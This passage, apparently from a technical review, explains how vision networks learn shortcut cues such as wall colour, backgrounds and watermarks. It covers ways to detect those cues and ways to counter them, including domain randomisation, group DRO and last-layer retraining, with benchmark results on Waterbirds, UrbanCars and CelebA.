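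Sparse autoencoders can reveal cues that nobody had thought of. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied one to Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects in pictures, and found a feature that responded strongly to regions containing hands. This suggests that the network may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut for recognising an object. But hands often hold these objects, and the feature's existence doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

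Going through thousands of entries takes a long time, so *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to examine the entries found in chest X-rays and rate each from 0 to 10. A 0 means real evidence of a collapsed lung, and a 10 means a clearly spurious cue such as a chest drain. Rating the entries takes medical knowledge, such as knowing that doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung. The rating is based on what the entry represents, so it doesn't show how much the classifier uses that entry.

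Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measured how much such entries matter. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have entries that also help to predict the computations of later layers. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they found the ten entries most strongly linked to the class and fixed them at their average values. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP, from 70% to 44% in a vision transformer trained with labels, and from 76% to 62% in DINO, which was trained without labels. Fixing random entries instead changed accuracy by at most six points, and in CLIP accuracy rose. The transcoders also accounted for the networks' predictions on single images more faithfully than sparse autoencoders did.

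These tests show that the chosen entries affect the answer, but an entry for a dog's fur would pass them as easily as one for the grass. The method also depends on its images. It calculates the strength of the link between entries s and t as

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t)

where w comes from the transcoder's weights. If an entry is never active in the available images, all its links have strength zero. A planted trigger that is missing from those images would therefore go unnoticed, just as it would with an attribution map.

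### Changing the suspected cue

All of these tools can suggest a cue, which someone can then test by changing the scene. In *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that judged whether street scenes contained a car, with 97.5% accuracy. To find candidate cues, they trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet scores small squares of the image separately and averages the scores, so the scores show which squares it counts as evidence of a car. From the highest-scoring 1% of squares, the researchers kept those that contained no part of a car. These showed things such as rubbish bins, kerbs and parts of buildings.

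They then copied each square to 198 positions in its own image and ran the ResNet on the altered images. The share of car-free scenes it labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%. Pasting creates artificial edges, which might have caused the errors, so the researchers repeated the test with control squares. On average, a suspected square changed the answer to "car" at 20.6 of the 198 positions, a random car-free square at 11.9, a suspected square blurred to a single colour at 8.0, and one with its pixels shuffled at 5.3. Edges therefore explain some of the errors, but the contents of the suspected squares explain more.

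The evidence supports the same procedure for a wall or floor. If a tool points to green walls, the next step is to repaint only those walls in several colours, including one that training linked to a different answer, and count how often the network gives that answer. This step is necessary even when the tool's output looks convincing. In CoinRun, the maps pointed to the end wall, but the actor ran straight through it once the researchers made it permeable. If repainting has no effect, the network isn't relying on the colour in those scenes, though it may still be relying on something else that nobody has tested.

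## What makes a network use the object instead?

Repainting the walls of a test house shows whether a robot relies on their colour. If the developer knows about this cue and can change it, repainting the walls during training can stop the robot from learning to rely on it. If the scenes can't be changed, the developer can instead use labels that record which cue each image contains. A few methods try to work without knowledge of the cue, but they are less reliable.

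### Randomising the cue

Robotics researchers call the repainting approach domain randomisation. The simulator keeps changing properties that don't matter to the task, so that they stop predicting the right answer. If bedrooms are no more likely to be green than kitchens, an agent gains nothing by heading for green walls. In the two-weight classifier, the updates to the wall's weight would cancel out and only the object's weight would grow.

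*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that generated the houses Hoftijzer and colleagues later painted. The program draws a floor plan, adds lighting, doors and furniture, and picks the materials. Walls get one of 40 plain colours or one of 122 textures, such as brick, and there are 55 floor materials. Objects can change material too, but only within their own category, so that they still look like what they are. The simulator can pick new materials every time it loads a house, so an agent can train in the same house many times without seeing the same walls.

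This takes little computing time. The program made 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation with four graphics processors. Training on more houses also helped agents in new ones. In houses designed by artists, success rose from 11.3% after training on 10 houses to 27.0% after training on 10,000. But this improvement doesn't measure the effect of repainting, because Deitke and colleagues didn't repeatedly change the materials in that comparison, and a larger set of houses has more floor plans and furniture as well as more wall colours.

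*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) isolates that effect better. Networks learned to locate a cube in simulated images and were then tested on real photographs. Randomising the textures cut the average error from 7.55 to 2.52 centimetres, and randomising the lighting as well made no further difference. Small changes in camera position helped, but large ones made the results worse.

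Too much variety can also make the task harder to learn. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied an agent that had to balance a pole on a cart using only images. With a small range of random appearances, the agent learned more slowly than one that always saw the same scene. With a large range, it performed worse, and its results varied a lot between appearances. The paper concludes that the agent had learned different behaviour for different appearances instead of the intended single behaviour that ignored them.

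Randomisation removes only the correlations that someone has chosen to remove. ProcTHOR still puts sofas in living rooms and groups chairs around dining tables, because real houses look like that, and an agent could learn to find a table by its chairs. Random materials also don't prepare an agent for every real surface. Without further training, Deitke and colleagues' standard agent succeeded in 9% of episodes in 3D scans of real homes. After training on such scans, it succeeded in 53%. The scans also differ from the generated houses in layout and objects, so the gap may not be due to surfaces alone.

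### Training for the worst-off group

A developer with a fixed set of photographs can't repaint the scenes, but people can label each photograph by its cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard test for this situation, a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

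| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

R(f) = max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g]

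A procedure called group DRO keeps a weight for each group of images. When a group's loss is high, its weight grows, and images from that group then change the network more.

This objective doesn't help much if the network can memorise its training images. With the usual settings, networks classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, whether they were trained ordinarily or with group DRO. Every group's loss was close to zero, so group DRO had little left to reduce. Accuracy on the worst group of new images was 60.0% after ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender is a misleading cue to hair colour, it was 41.1% for both.

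Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the networks from fitting every training example. Networks trained the ordinary way no longer fit the rare group, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. With group DRO, it reached 84.6%. The next table shows the results after they tuned each method's settings separately.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
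|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Each group sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the network each group equally often. On a language task, however, this simpler method had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. The fall in average accuracy is expected because the background usually matches the correct label in the images being averaged.

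### Retraining only the last layer

Sagawa and colleagues trained every layer of the network with the new objective. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) changed only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of held-out images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

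The new layer could use only features that the network already had, so the network must have already learned good features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. These networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave bird features too little weight relative to background features. Hoftijzer and colleagues' first room classifier likewise made little use of the furniture information in CLIP's embeddings.

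These networks may have learned many of their bird features when they were pretrained to classify ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, including a tint and a border. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. With a pretrained ResNet-50 and photographs of birds, retraining the last layer alone gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

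But pretraining isn't always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Even when the easy digit always matched the label and the networks relied on it completely, a new last layer could identify a second digit or a piece of clothing in the bottom half. It was much worse at telling cars from trucks, which are harder still. A network can apparently learn the object's features alongside a perfect shortcut, unless they are far harder than the shortcut.

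Earlier layers can also favour the wrong cue. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

A new last layer does not remove the shortcut's features either. When Le and colleagues applied the method to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82% in a ResNet-18 and from 66% to 86% in a vision transformer, but the neurons' average spurious score hardly changed, as on the skin images. A developer who later trained another last layer on biased photographs could bring the shortcut back.

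### When nobody knows the cue

Both group DRO and last-layer retraining need someone to name the cue and label images by it. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) instead assume that if a task is hard, a rule simple enough for a tiny network to learn is probably a shortcut.

They first train a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. It gives each training image i a probability p of having its correct label, and the image then receives the weight

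wᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A much larger network then trains on the same images. Each image's loss is multiplied by its weight and divided by the sum of the weights in the batch, so images that the tiny network classifies easily have little influence.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 30% of the training images they added either a short line, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint pattern of noise. After ordinary training, the large network did badly when the cues were swapped between classes. After training with the weights, it did about equally well whether the cue was right, wrong or missing.

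The first network had to be small. Weights from it identified which images contained the cue with about 91% accuracy. Weights from a network as large as the final one were only 70% accurate, the same as labeling every image free of the cue. The larger network had also learned to classify the normal images, so all the images were easy for it to classify.

The tiny network can make the same mistake if the intended feature is easy. Dagaev and colleagues found smaller benefits for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. They suggest that the tiny network learned some real differences between the classes, and so reduced the weight of good images. They know of no procedure that guarantees the right size for the tiny network.

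They also propose using the tiny network to check datasets for shortcuts. If it does nearly as well as a large network, the dataset may contain one. On handwritten digits whose colour indicated the correct answer, the tiny network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%. But the tiny network still scored 90.8% on ordinary digits, against 99.6% for the large one, so a high score doesn't prove that the dataset contains a shortcut.

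The method would probably not help with the painted houses. Every training example contained the cue, so all the examples would look about equally easy, and dividing by the sum of the weights would make them count equally again. No method can solve this problem from the training data alone. As Alavi points out, two accounts of how the data arose can fit the data equally well and still differ on which cue will keep working.

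### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The network must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle appears in front of a city or country scene, next to a city object like a fire hydrant or a country object like a cow. The scene and the object each match the vehicle in 95% of training images, independently of each other.

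An ordinarily trained network scored about 97.6% on images like the training set. The table shows how many percentage points it lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer, and the same figures for group DRO with different labels.

| Training on UrbanCars | Wrong scene | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, scene labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
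| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Dealing with one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. With last-layer retraining, that loss also rose, but only by about a fifth to a quarter.

Methods that guess the labels had this problem too. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. When the first network was trained for one pass through the data, it mostly followed the scene, so giving its mistakes more weight reduced the second network's loss from a wrong scene but increased its loss from a wrong object. After two passes, the first network followed the object about as much as the scene, and the effect on the second network was reversed.

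It may seem that the network switches its reliance from one cue to the other, but Alavi shows that accuracy can fall without any switch. In a simple linear model, the network is right when

object + agreeing cues − conflicting cues > 0

where each term is the strength of that part's contribution. Suppose the object contributes 2, the background 2 and a watermark 3. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the answer is right. Once training has removed the background's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The watermark has no more weight relative to the object than before. The background had been making up for it, and now it no longer does. When both cues are misleading, the total improves from −3 to −1.

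Alavi found this pattern in a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising the watermarks as well raised it to 98.2%. Removing one shortcut can therefore improve a network overall even if it makes some images harder to classify.

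Li and colleagues also found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The watermark acts like a weak backdoor trigger that occurs naturally in the training data.

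Training against the texture shortcut reportedly made the watermark shortcut worse, because the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is three photographs, since ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy from the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The UrbanCars results are much better evidence that fixing one shortcut can increase the errors from another.

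To handle several cues at once, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, and one more layer that sets how much weight each one gets. On UrbanCars this kept all three losses below 6 points. The developer doesn't have to label any images, but must know every cue and have a way to alter it.

### Newer comparisons and larger models

Most figures for group DRO and last-layer retraining come from papers that used different tuning procedures. Alavi trained all the methods from the same pretrained ResNet-50 with the same optimiser. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

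| Method | What it needs | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing extra | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Cue labels for tuning | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | Cue labels in training | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue labels on held-out images | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | Class labels on held-out images | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
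| Exact edits | A known cue and a way to change it | 94.0% | 94.1% | not tested |
| Generated edits | AI models that find and edit the cue | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Of the methods that use cue labels, last-layer retraining needs the least compute, and it performed best on all three datasets. Group DRO did worse on Waterbirds than in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Alavi always used the network from the end of training instead of stopping at the best point. ShortcutProbe did surprisingly well without cue labels but gave no improvement on Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds.

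Changing the cue directly worked best where it was possible. Waterbirds and UrbanCars give this approach an advantage because their images are collages, so a program can swap the background perfectly. For the generated edits, AI models compared images the network got wrong with images it confidently got right, suggested what the misleading cue might be, and edited the pictures. They correctly suggested the background on Waterbirds. The editing was less reliable, since only 14 to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background.

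Bad edits can also reduce accuracy. In the dataset with watermarks, Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with a bird of the other class while keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such edits make the bird a less reliable cue, while the watermark remains as predictive as before.

There is less evidence about larger models. Recent papers such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still use a pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds. Alavi repeated the watermark experiment with CLIP's vision transformer, and removing one shortcut again lowered accuracy on images where the other was misleading.

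More pretraining data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested vision transformers on Xiao and colleagues' images with pasted backgrounds. When the background came from a random group, a model trained only on ImageNet lost 5.4 points of accuracy. A model pretrained on 3.6 billion images lost 10.4 points if only its last layer was then trained on ImageNet, and 4.4 if the whole network was. However, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset may remove the robustness a model gains from general pretraining.
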